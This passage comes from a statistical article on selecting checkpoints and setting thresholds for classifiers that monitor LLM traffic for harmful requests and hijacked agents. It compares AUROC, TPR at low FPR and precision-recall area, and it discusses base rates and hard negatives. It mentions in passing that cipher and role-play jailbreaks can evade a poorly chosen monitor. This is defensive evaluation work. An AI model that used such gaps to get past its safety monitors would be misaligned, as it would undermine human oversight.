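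Hanley and McNeil also offered a shortcut that needs only the AUROC, θ. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (Cho, Matthews and Harel, 2018) gives it as Q₁ = θ/(2 − θ) and Q₂ = 2θ²/(1 + θ), which is correct if the scores follow exponential distributions. The shortcut gives 0.0142 for B, which is close to the true value, but 0.0096 for A, which is about 50% too high. Developers are better off with the method in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988), because it assumes nothing about the shape of the score distributions.

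That method is easy to do by hand on the fifteen items from the first section. Each harmful item gets the share of harmless items it outscores, which for checkpoint A is 1, 1, 0.9, 0.75 and 0.6. The sample variance of these shares is 0.03, and dividing by the five items gives 0.006. Each harmless item gets the share of harmful items that outscore it: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and six times 1. Their variance is 0.047, and dividing by ten gives 0.0047. The sum is 0.0107, and its square root is a standard error of 0.10. Checkpoint A's lead in AUROC was only 0.03, too small to show that it is better. On sets this small the method can also be biased, as Brunner and Konietschke point out, by an amount that depends on the unknown distributions of the scores.

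Researchers often compare models by AUROC on small samples. Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, compared twelve models on hospital records and required at least 150 cases of each class for one group of prediction tasks and 40 for another. With 150 of each, A's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to tell good models from mediocre ones. But with only 150 negatives, a 1% FPR would allow one false positive, and a 0.1% FPR would allow none.

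### How often each criterion picks the wrong checkpoint

Standard errors of 0.0065 in AUROC and 5.8 points in TPR aren't directly comparable, so each has to be judged relative to the difference between two checkpoints on that metric.

At a target of 1% FPR, checkpoint B's true TPR is 6.3 points higher than A's. If the two checkpoints' errors were independent, the difference in measured TPR would have a standard error of 7.1 points, and selection by TPR would wrongly pick A about 19% of the time. A's lead in AUROC is 0.051, with a standard error of 0.016, so selection by AUROC would wrongly pick A more than 999 times in 1,000, and even more often with more data.

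The next comparison replaces B with a checkpoint C, whose harmful scores have mean 2.7 and standard deviation 1. Their distribution has the same shape as A's but is slightly higher, so C has a higher TPR than A at every FPR and a higher AUROC (0.972 against 0.961). At 1% FPR, C catches 65% of harmful items and A catches 57%. With 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items and independent errors, choosing by AUROC gives the wrong checkpoint 11% of the time, compared with 17% for TPR at 1% FPR and about 32% for TPR at 0.1% FPR. Matching AUROC's error rate would take 1.7 times as many items of both kinds for TPR at 1% FPR and about 7.5 times as many at 0.1%.

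In this example, selecting by TPR at 1% FPR makes the choice of checkpoint modestly less reliable, but at 0.1% FPR the choice is close to random.

These error rates are too pessimistic in one respect. Developers score all checkpoints on the same items, so a set with unusually hard attacks lowers every checkpoint's result and partly cancels out of the comparison. Hanley and McNeil made this point about medical scans in *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), which gives a table for working out how much the shared cases reduce the standard error of a difference in AUROC. If the errors of A and C have the same correlation under every criterion, the chance of picking the wrong one becomes:

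| Correlation of errors | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 9% | 26% |
| 0.8 | 0.4% | 2% | 16% |

The correlation is probably lower for TPR at a strict FPR than for AUROC. Two checkpoints can score most of the harmless items similarly but differ on which ten score highest, and those ten set the threshold. Sharing items helps only if the criterion would favour the right checkpoint without sampling noise. With a correlation of 0.8, selecting between A and B by TPR at 1% FPR would pick the wrong checkpoint only about 4% of the time, while selecting by AUROC would still pick the wrong one virtually every time.

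Developers can also collect more harmless items, which usually cost much less than realistic attacks. Keeping the 200 harmful items and going back to independent errors, the chance of picking A over C is:

| Harmless items | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11% | 17% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 9% | 7% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 6% | 7% |

A larger harmless set barely improves the AUROC estimate, because most of its error comes from the harmful items. It improves the TPR estimate much more, and with 10,000 harmless items TPR at 1% FPR is slightly more reliable than AUROC, even in a case that suits AUROC. A and C already rank most harmful items above nearly all harmless ones. Those items add almost the maximum to either checkpoint's AUROC, so they barely help show which is better, whereas a threshold near the middle of the harmful scores separates the two quite well.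 AUROC is therefore steadier in this example only because it avoids a badly placed threshold, and a larger harmless set removes most of that problem.

### The false-positive rate behind a threshold

The developer also needs to know what FPR a threshold will really give. This question has an exact answer that doesn't depend on the classifier, as long as its scores have no ties.

Take each harmless validation item and find the share of all harmless traffic that scores at or above it. Nobody can observe these shares, but for randomly chosen items they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the scores look like. The k-th highest score has the k-th smallest share. A standard result on ordered random numbers then says that a threshold at the k-th highest of n harmless scores has a realised FPR that follows the distribution

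Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1)

With n = 1,000 and k = 10, the realised FPR has a mean of almost exactly 1%, but the middle 95% of its distribution runs from 0.48% to 1.70%. Over that range, checkpoint A's true TPR varies from 46% to 65%, depending only on which harmless items ended up in the validation set. The realised FPR has a 46% chance of exceeding 1%. Putting the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, as in the first section's rule, flags the same ten validation items but raises the mean FPR to 1.1% and the chance of exceeding 1% to 58%.

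With only 100 harmless items, a target false-positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at the highest harmless score. The 95% range for the true false-positive rate is then 0.03% to 3.6%, and A's true TPR could be anywhere from 16% to 76%. One hundred items are too few for a target of 0.1%, since even a threshold at the highest score has a 90% chance of giving a true false-positive rate above 0.1%.

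A single outlier can shift such a threshold a lot. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that estimates shoppers' ages and set its threshold just above the highest age estimate for anyone under 18. On simulated samples of 60, 600 and 1,500 minors, the threshold was 23.4, 26.9 and 25.1 years. One outlier in the sample of 600 pushed its threshold above that of the largest sample. The system would have let 71% of adults through without a check using the threshold from the sample of 600, compared with 77% using the one from the largest sample.

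Malware testers face the same problem at even lower FPRs. Berlin and Saxe (2016), in *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples*, calculate that a tester needs about a million harmless files to estimate an FPR between 0.001% and 0.1% to within half its value with 95% confidence. About 10,000 malicious files are enough to estimate the TPR to within 1% of its value. They also show that small samples tend to make a detector look better than it is. If a fixed threshold has a true FPR of 0.1%, then 1,000 harmless files produce no false flags 37% of the time and two or more only 26% of the time, so the measured rate is more likely to be too low than too high. On their own detector, a smaller sample produced a better-looking ROC curve than 1.3 million files.

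Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned the exact distribution into a rule for setting thresholds. To show first that the obvious method fails, they simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each, about half of them harmless, and on each one chose the lowest threshold whose measured FPR was at most 5%. Only about half of those thresholds had a true FPR under 5%, and five-fold cross-validation did no better.

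Their rule asks the user for a cap α and also for a tolerance δ, the chance of exceeding the cap that the user will accept. It needs n harmless items that played no part in training. If the classifier flags everything strictly above the m-th highest of their scores, its true FPR exceeds α only when fewer than m of the n items lie above the correct threshold. The probability of that is

the sum over j from 0 to m − 1 of C(n, j) × αʲ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ

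where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The rule takes the largest m for which this sum is at most δ. With 1,000 harmless items, a cap of 1% and a tolerance of 5%, m is 5, so the classifier may flag four validation items instead of ten. Its FPR will be about 0.5% on average, and A's TPR drops from 57% to about 47%. That is a high price for the guarantee, but it falls with more data: with 10,000 harmless items the rule allows 83 false flags, and A's TPR is about 54%.

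When m is 1, the sum is just (1 − α)ⁿ. If even that is above δ, no threshold taken from the scores can meet the guarantee, so the rule has a minimum size:

n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α)

Guaranteeing an FPR cap at 95% confidence requires at least 59 harmless items for a cap of 5%, 299 for 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. At these minimum sizes, the threshold must be the highest score in the set. With 299 items and a 1% cap, the expected FPR is 0.33% and A catches only about 42% of harmful items.

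Tong, Feng and Li also compare classifiers by drawing a band around each one's curve. They prefer one classifier only where the lower edge of its band is above the upper edge of the other's. In a simulation with 1,000 items, one classifier had much more widely spread scores for the class it was meant to detect, rather like checkpoint B. The bands showed that it was better at false-positive-rate caps below 5%. On gene-activity data from 498 tumours, the bands of two methods overlapped at every cap, so neither was preferred.

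### Selection bias

The problem is worse with more than two checkpoints, and developers often compare dozens. If 20 candidates are equally good and have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest measured result exceeds the true value by 1.87 standard errors on average. If all 20 were as good as A, with a true TPR of 57% at 1% FPR, the highest measured TPR would be about 68%. The highest measured AUROC would be about 0.974, compared with a true value of 0.961. The average excess is 1.2 standard errors with 5 candidates and 2.5 with 100.

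Choosing among equally good checkpoints does no harm, but selecting by TPR can favor one whose threshold is too low. If a checkpoint's harmless validation items happen to score low, its threshold is set too low, which raises its measured TPR. For the 20 copies of A, this accounts for about 7 of the winner's 11 excess points. A developer who kept the threshold from the selection stage would have a true FPR of about 1.5%, well over the 1% cap.

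When candidates do differ, noise also reduces the gain from selecting among them. Suppose the true TPRs of the 20 candidates at 1% FPR have a standard deviation of 3 points. Picking the best candidate would gain 5.6 points on average over picking at random. If the differences between candidates and the measurement errors are normally distributed, selecting by a measured criterion gains that amount multiplied by the criterion's correlation with true TPR at the target FPR. For measured TPR with a standard error of 5.8 points, this correlation is 3/√(3² + 5.8²) = 0.46, so the gain is only 2.6 points.

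The same calculation shows when AUROC is the better criterion for this operator. For checkpoints with ROC curves shaped like A's, a spread of 3 points in TPR goes with a spread of about 0.0045 in AUROC, so measured AUROC has a correlation of 0.57 with true AUROC. Its correlation with true TPR is 0.57 times the correlation between true AUROC and true TPR. At 1% FPR, AUROC therefore selects better if true AUROC and true TPR have a correlation above 0.80 across the candidates. At 0.1% FPR, this threshold is only about 0.4. If the candidates' errors have a correlation of 0.8 because the candidates share a validation set, the threshold at 1% FPR rises to about 0.9. The case for AUROC is therefore strongest when the target FPR is low, the validation set is small and the candidates' ROC curves seldom cross.

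Cawley and Talbot (2010) argued in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that, in general, low variance in a selection criterion matters at least as much as lack of bias. They found that selecting models based on noise in the criterion often reduced performance by as much as the differences between learning algorithms. This supports the previous section's argument for using AUROC as a less noisy stand-in for true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate.

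Choosing among neighbouring checkpoints from one training run inflates the winner's result less than choosing among independent ones. Neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights, so they score items similarly and make similar errors. An error they all share raises or lowers their results together and gives none an advantage. If the errors of 20 equally good checkpoints have correlation r, the winner's result is too high by about 1.87 × √(1 − r) standard errors. At r = 0.9 that is 0.6 standard errors, or 3.4 points for A's TPR at 1% FPR. Classifiers that differ in seed, layer or training recipe have less in common, so choosing among them needs more caution than choosing among epochs.

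### Remedies and their limits

The paired bootstrap estimates how much a lead between two checkpoints would vary across validation sets. The developer randomly resamples the 200 harmful items and the 1,000 harmless items separately, with replacement, keeping each set the same size. Both checkpoints keep their original scores for these items. The developer resets each checkpoint's threshold on the resampled harmless items, recomputes both TPRs, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences estimates the standard error of the lead. This estimate accounts for the items the checkpoints share and doesn't require a formula for the slope. The selection rule then determines how large a lead should count as real.

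Resetting the thresholds in every bootstrap resample is essential, because keeping them fixed leaves out most of the error at low FPRs. Even then, the bootstrap can't produce a score for a harmless item higher than the highest in the validation set. At 0.1% FPR with 1,000 harmless items, the threshold takes only a few values and the top-scoring item is missing from 37% of the resamples, so the resulting interval is not very trustworthy.

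The bootstrap also assumes that items are independent, but those in attack datasets often aren't, since one jailbreak template can supply fifty prompts. *Sample Size Planning for Classification Models* (Beleites, Neugebauer and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier that recognised 91% of one type of breast cancer cell when measurements were split at random between training and testing, but only 31% when each batch of cells was kept together. The independent cases were the batches, not the individual measurements. A developer should likewise resample whole templates or sources, and will often find that 200 harmful items carry much less information than 200 independent ones would.

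Cross-validation lets every labelled item serve for validation, which helps when data are scarce. But Beleites and colleagues stress that it doesn't remove the error that comes from having few items. Even if the models trained on different folds gave identical answers, their average result would still depend on which items were in the dataset. They conclude that testing a good classifier usually takes 75 to 100 cases, and that showing one classifier to be better than another often takes hundreds. Cross-validation also makes the threshold for TPR at a low FPR depend on very few items. Splitting 1,000 harmless items into five folds leaves 200 in each, so only two items set the threshold for a 1% FPR in each fold. Pooling the scores from all the folds avoids this, but five separately trained models may not score on the same scale. Cross-validation can help choose a layer or a learning rate,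 but the developer still has to pick a checkpoint from the final training run.

For successive checkpoints, the developer can average the criterion over each checkpoint and its neighbours, then choose the middle checkpoint of the stretch with the best average. Averaging over five epochs cuts the error specific to each epoch by more than half, but it doesn't reduce errors the neighbours share, such as those caused by an unusual harmless item that they all score highly. It also blurs a real peak if the classifier improves and then deteriorates within a few epochs, and it doesn't work for seeds, which have no natural order.

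The developer can reduce the threshold error by smoothing the tail, which means fitting a curve to all the harmless scores and reading the threshold off the curve instead of using the tenth-highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, this makes the threshold from 1,000 items about twice as precise at 1% FPR and four times as precise at 0.1%. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, use this approach to avoid the minimum sample size, assuming that the features of both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. They mention a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the class whose error rate they want to cap, too few for the rule without these assumptions, which needs at least 59.

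The gain from smoothing depends on modeling the tail correctly, where there is the least data to check the fit. *A Comparison of Parametric and Nonparametric Approaches to ROC Analysis* (Hajian-Tilaki, Hanley and colleagues) notes the concern that a model based on normal distributions may distort accuracy estimates when the scores aren't normal. The distortion can be large for thresholds. If harmless scores follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal distribution, a threshold from a fitted normal curve gives a true FPR of 1.5% for a target of 1%. For a target of 0.1%, it gives about 0.5%, five times the target. Smoothing is safer for ranking checkpoints than for setting the final threshold, because an error they share may leave their order unchanged.

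Setting the final threshold on a fresh set of harmless items removes the bias that comes from reusing the items used for selection. The set needs no harmful items, so it can be large, and the rule of Tong, Feng and Li then limits the chance that the false-positive rate exceeds the cap. This guarantee holds only if the items are independent and come from the same distribution as the live traffic. Resetting the threshold also can't correct a bad choice of checkpoint.

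## Class imbalance in the validation set and in traffic

The validation sets in the last section's examples mostly had one harmful item for every five harmless ones, while live traffic may have one for every 10,000. Validation results still apply to traffic if the items in each class are typical of those in traffic. TPR and FPR are each calculated within a single class, and AUROC compares a random item from one class with a random item from the other, so none of them depends on the ratio between the classes. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, confirmed this for AUROC on simulated sets of 10,000 items. Each classifier's median AUROC stayed the same whether positives made up half, a tenth or a hundredth of the set.

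The noise in an AUROC estimate depends on how many items each class has, not on the ratio between them. Hermary, Mejri and Aouada (2026), in *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection*, computed AUROC for random predictions at ratios up to 99 to 1. The average was 0.5 at every ratio, but at the most extreme ratios, the runs that scored above 0.5 exceeded it by about 0.25, so a useless detector could easily score 0.75. A deviation of that size is expected when the rarer class has a single item, because that item is equally likely to rank anywhere. With 100 anomalies and 9,900 normal items, the ratio is still 99 to 1, but the standard error is only 0.03.

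For checkpoint A, the formulas from the last section give these standard errors:

| Validation set | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 0.0065 | 5.8 points | 10.4 points |
| 2,000 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 0.0032 | 4.8 points | 10.0 points |
| 200 harmful, 10,000 harmless | 0.0060 | 3.8 points | 4.5 points |

Having ten times as many harmful items halves the error in AUROC but barely improves the estimate of TPR at 0.1% FPR. Having ten times as many harmless items mainly improves the TPR estimate, and these are easier to collect because ordinary traffic can be labelled harmless with few errors. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 labelled this way contains about one mislabelled item. That item can still distort the threshold, because a 0.1% target leaves only ten items above it and a good checkpoint will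 score the mislabelled item high enough to be one of them. The developer should read the few dozen highest-scoring "harmless" items under each checkpoint before trusting the threshold.

Discarding items to reach a preferred class ratio is a mistake. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020) uses an image classifier to find agama lizards, which appeared in one image in 1,000. To estimate its precision when one image in 100 shows a lizard, one can either recalculate from all the images or discard most of those without lizards. The paper repeats the second method with 30 different random discards, and the resulting curves vary considerably, although each uses 5,000 images. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) instead reweights its results to attack rates between 1% and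 10%, so that every attack in the test set counts at every rate.

### How prevalence sets the target

Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, does depend on prevalence. With π for prevalence as before,

precision = π × TPR ÷ [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

If one in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, the service with a million exchanges a day receives 100 harmful ones daily. A classifier with a TPR of 60% at 1% FPR catches 60 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, for a precision of 0.6%. At a higher threshold, with a TPR of 40% at 0.05% FPR, it catches a third fewer harmful exchanges (40) but flags 95% fewer harmless ones (about 500), which raises precision to about 7%.

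Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of them at that FPR, 58% of its alarms are real. The detection rate therefore affects precision much less than the FPR does. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate.

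This is often hard to see in published results because their test sets contain so many attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacked, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one at the threshold they had set on training data, a precision of 7.6%. On a test set that was half attacks, its precision at the same threshold would be about 80%.

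An operator who wants a share p of flags to be correct can turn the formula round:

FPR = TPR × [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − p) ÷ p]

If one item in 10,000 is harmful and the TPR is 50%, the classifier needs an FPR of 0.005% for half its flags to be correct, or 0.045% for one in ten to be correct. The precision required depends on what happens to a flagged exchange. A precision of 1% may be fine if a larger classifier checks the exchange, as in the system Cunningham and colleagues describe, but it is clearly too low if the operator bans the account. Where human reviewers read the flags, their capacity already limits how many the classifier can raise.

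Once the operator has chosen a target FPR, prevalence no longer affects the comparison, because the checkpoint with the higher TPR also has the higher precision at any prevalence. If the operator fixes precision instead, the checkpoints can run at different FPRs, and the difference in TPR between them can grow. For example, if one item in 10,000 is harmful and one flag in ten must be correct, checkpoint A must run at an FPR of 0.01%, where it catches 11% of harmful items. Checkpoint B can run at 0.04%, where it catches 43%.

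Estimating precision accurately requires an accurate estimate of FPR. Brabec and colleagues point out that 10,000 negatives give only ten false positives at an FPR of 0.1%, and when harmful items are rare, the relative error in that count causes nearly the same relative error in precision.

### Which harmless items

So far we have treated all harmless items as alike. But developers often add hard negatives to a validation set because classifiers make mistakes on them, and this creates an imbalance within the harmless class.

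Suppose half the harmless validation items are hard negatives, which a checkpoint flags 10% of the time, and the rest are ordinary requests, which it flags 0.1% of the time. The measured FPR is about 5%. If hard negatives are only 1% of harmless traffic, the FPR in traffic is 0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. A developer who assumed the 5% also held in traffic would raise the threshold far too high and miss attacks as a result.

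The remedy is to weight each group by its share of harmless traffic:

FPR in traffic = sum over groups of (share of harmless traffic) × (FPR in that group)

To set the threshold, the developer goes through the harmless items from highest score to lowest, adding up their weights instead of counting them, until the total reaches the target.

Reweighting can change which checkpoint ranks higher, as well as its threshold. For example, two new checkpoints, D and E, might have scores that are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every group. Both give ordinary requests a mean score of 0. D gives hard negatives a mean of 1.5 and harmful items a mean of 3, while E gives them means of 0.5 and 2.7. D therefore separates harmful items from ordinary requests better than E does, but separates them from hard negatives less well.

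| Share of hard negatives among harmless items | TPR of D at 1% FPR | TPR of E at 1% FPR | AUROC of D | AUROC of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the validation set | 29% | 52% | 0.919 | 0.956 |
| 1%, as in traffic | 73% | 64% | 0.982 | 0.972 |

Both criteria pick E on the raw validation set and D after reweighting. AUROC doesn't depend on the ratio between the classes, but the wrong mix of items within one class can still distort it. If the developer chose D but kept the threshold from the raw set, D's FPR in traffic would be about 0.04% instead of 1%, and it would still catch only 29% of harmful items.

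D still isn't automatically the right choice, because at its reweighted threshold it flags 18% of hard negatives, compared with 3% for E. The hard negatives may come from a small group of people, such as biology students or security researchers, who would find the service close to unusable. Their false positives barely change the FPR over all traffic, so an operator who wants to protect them can set a separate cap on the FPR among hard negatives.

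The weights also make the estimates less precise. With 500 hard negatives and 500 ordinary requests, each ordinary request counts for about 0.2% of traffic, so false positives on five of them bring the estimated FPR to about 1%. The threshold is then about as noisy as one set on 500 harmless items, although the developer collected 1,000. Ordinary traffic is more useful for setting a threshold, and hard negatives are useful mainly for measuring the FPR among hard negatives.

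Nobody knows the right weights exactly. Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of hard negatives while holding the attack rate at 2%, and the precision of the detector mentioned above ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. Since the threshold and the attacks stayed the same, its FPR must have more than tripled between the highest precision and the lowest. Even two samples of supposedly ordinary traffic can differ this much. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. An operator's own logs are the best guide to the mix. Without them, it makes sense to rank the checkpoints under several plausible mixes and see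 whether the top one changes.

### Where harmful items come from

Weighting is harder for the harmful class because a random sample of traffic contains so few harmful exchanges. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, finding 100 of them would mean reading about a million exchanges. Developers therefore add harmful examples to the validation set by reading exchanges that an existing classifier has flagged, paying people to write attacks, or generating attacks with another model.

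When the enrichment follows a known sampling scheme, weights can undo it. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, tested AI scanners that read transcripts of AI agents to find flaws in the benchmarks the agents were taking. For each benchmark, they aimed to have people read 25 transcripts that a scanner had flagged and 25 that it hadn't. They then weighted each transcript by the number in its group divided by the number read from that group. They had calculated that they needed about 100 confirmed positives to estimate a true TPR of 85% to within 8.5 points. At a prevalence of 10%, random sampling would require reading around 1,000 transcripts to find that many. Even with the enriched sample they struggled to reach 100, and their intervals were wide.

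The method becomes unreliable when attacks are as rare as they are on a chat service. Suppose that, in the million exchanges from before, an existing classifier flags 60 of the 100 harmful ones along with 1% of the rest. The other 40 are among the roughly 990,000 exchanges it didn't flag. A reviewer who reads 1,000 of these at random has about a 4% chance of finding even one, and each one found would count as 990. The estimated number of missed attacks would be either zero or at least about 990, when the true number is 40. Using only the flagged exchanges avoids the huge weights but favours any checkpoint that resembles the old classifier, because the set excludes attacks the old one missed.

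Attacks written by hired testers or by a model have no sampling probabilities, so the mix of attacks in the validation set mostly reflects what was easy to collect.

### Which attacks

A pooled TPR, taken over all harmful items together, follows the commonest type of attack. Suppose 200 harmful validation items consist of 160 direct requests, 30 requests dressed up as role-play and 10 written in a cipher. Two checkpoints, F and G, have these true TPRs at the target FPR:

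| | Direct | Role-play | Cipher | Pooled | Equal weights | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 90% | 60% | 10% | 81.5% | 53% | 10% |
| G | 85% | 65% | 60% | 80.8% | 70% | 60% |

F has a slightly higher pooled TPR than G, even though it misses nearly all the cipher examples. G scores much higher on stratified TPR, which averages the groups' TPRs with weights the developer chooses (here equal ones), and on worst-group TPR, which is the lowest TPR in any group. Pooled AUROC has the same weakness as pooled TPR, and the developer can stratify it in the same way.

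Real datasets can be just as lopsided. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded AgentDojo runs of five language models, and 81.3% of the hijacked runs came from one model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A pooled TPR on those runs would largely measure how well a detector recognises hijacks of that model.

Traffic supplies the weights for harmless items, and it would do the same for attacks if their mix were known and stable. But attackers can choose their technique, and a determined one will keep trying until something works, which is a good reason to look at the worst group. F stops one in ten attempts by an attacker who knows the cipher, however well it handles direct requests.

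Both alternatives need many more harmful items. With the group sizes above, and ignoring error in the threshold, the standard error is about 3 points for G's pooled TPR, 6 points for its equally weighted TPR, and 15 points for its TPR on the cipher alone. Reducing that last figure to 5 points would take about 100 items in the group, so a set with ten attack types would need about 1,000. Because all the groups share one threshold, adding harmless items improves the estimate for every group, while adding attacks doesn't reduce the error from the threshold.

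The worst-group TPR is also biased downwards, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that came out low by chance. If a checkpoint's true TPR is 60% on each of ten attack types and the set has 20 items of each, the lowest measured TPR will be about 43% on average. A ranking of checkpoints by worst-group TPR therefore partly reflects chance in small groups. It helps to merge attack types that work in similar ways, and to check only whether a checkpoint is clearly bad at some type, since 20 items are enough to detect a TPR of 10% but not to distinguish 55% from 65%.

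### The dispute over precision–recall area

Many machine-learning researchers would suggest another criterion for imbalanced data, the area under the precision–recall curve. The curve plots precision against TPR, also called recall, as the threshold drops. The area is roughly the average of the precisions measured with the threshold set at each harmful item's score.

Davis and Goadrich (2006) proved in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that one classifier's ROC curve dominates another's exactly when its precision–recall curve does, so the areas under the two kinds of curve can rank the classifiers differently only when the curves cross. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, the first classifier had an AUROC of 0.813 and a precision–recall area of 0.514, while the second had an AUROC of 0.875 and a precision–recall area of 0.038. The first had a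 much higher precision–recall area because it ranked over half of the positives very high.

In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two classifiers that both had an AUROC of 0.8 but ranked their top-scoring items differently. The simulated score distributions imply TPRs of 4% and 32% at 1% FPR. Their precision–recall areas also differed. The paper then compared programs that search genomes for one kind of gene, using a set of 111 genes and 13,444 other candidates. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC (0.886) but a precision–recall area of 0.054, while MiRFinder had an AUROC of 0.772 and the highest precision–recall area (0.106). The paper covers evaluating finished models, not choosing among candidates during training.

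The main objection comes from McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They wrote both areas as averages over thresholds t placed at the scores of harmful items:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

precision–recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) ÷ share of all items scoring above t]

The only model-dependent difference between AUROC and precision–recall area is that precision–recall area divides the false-positive rate by the share of items above the threshold. That share is small at high thresholds, so false positives there count for more. Swapping two neighbouring items that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises precision–recall area more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that class imbalance is no reason to prefer either measure, and that the choice should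 depend on which mistakes matter. They also prove that, under certain conditions, precision–recall area favours improvements for whichever subgroup has the higher prevalence.

The belief that precision–recall area is better than AUROC for imbalanced classes is widespread. A search of over 1.5 million papers found 424 that repeated it, 167 of them without a citation. The source cited most often was Davis and Goadrich, which said only that the precision–recall curve can be more informative than the ROC curve and did not recommend the area under it. Guidance on medical AI also disputes the belief. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) finds no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and criticizes precision–recall area and partial AUC for mixing how well a model separates the classes with how much its errors matter.

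That mixture is an advantage when choosing a safety classifier's checkpoint, because the choice should reflect how bad each kind of error is. McDermott and colleagues recommend precision–recall area when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups isn't at stake, as in picking molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC when misses are worse, as in cancer screening, because the threshold will then be low. A safety classifier doesn't fit either case neatly. A miss may be terrible, but the cap on false positives forces a high threshold, so mistakes near the top of the ranking are still the ones that matter.

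Precision–recall area has a different drawback for this job, which is that it depends on prevalence. Brabec and colleagues showed that changing the prevalence can reverse the order of two classifiers. It does so for checkpoints A and B:

| Share of harmful items | Precision–recall area, A | Precision–recall area, B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
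| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

On a validation set with 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, precision–recall area and AUROC both pick checkpoint A, although B catches more harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate. Switching from AUROC to precision–recall area because of the imbalance would therefore not have helped the developer. Precision–recall area also depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless items, and Richardson and colleagues found that neither dividing it by a random classifier's score nor subtracting that score removes this dependence.

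Recalculating the area under the precision-recall curve for the prevalence in traffic gives the right answer here only if the harmless set is large enough. With 1,000 harmless items and a prevalence of one in 10,000, the first false positive raises the FPR to 0.1%, which brings precision below 10%. Nearly all the area then comes from harmful items that outscore every harmless one. The criterion is then effectively TPR at zero false positives, which depends on the single highest-scoring harmless item and is noisier than TPR at 1% FPR.

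Richardson and colleagues instead recommend partial AUC when the top of the ranking matters. In their simulations, partial AUC up to 10% FPR distinguished between classifiers like Saito and Rehmsmeier's and did not change with the class ratio. That limit is too high for a safety classifier, and A would still beat B under it. With a limit near the operator's FPR cap, partial AUC emphasizes the top of the ranking, as precision–recall area was meant to, and the developer can compute it without guessing the prevalence of attacks.

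## Experiments that select by one measure and score by another

The comparisons so far have used invented checkpoints with known ROC curves. Experiments on real classifiers can show how often the criteria lead to different choices and how much performance is lost by using the wrong one. The usual design is to train many candidates, pick one by each criterion, and score the picks by the measure that matters in use.

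### What a mismatch costs

Škvára and colleagues ran this experiment on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal data look like and give unusual items high scores. They started with 36 public datasets. When a dataset had several classes, they treated the largest as normal and each of the others in turn as the anomaly, which produced 172 datasets in all. They trained on 80% of the normal items and tested on the other 20% and the anomalies.

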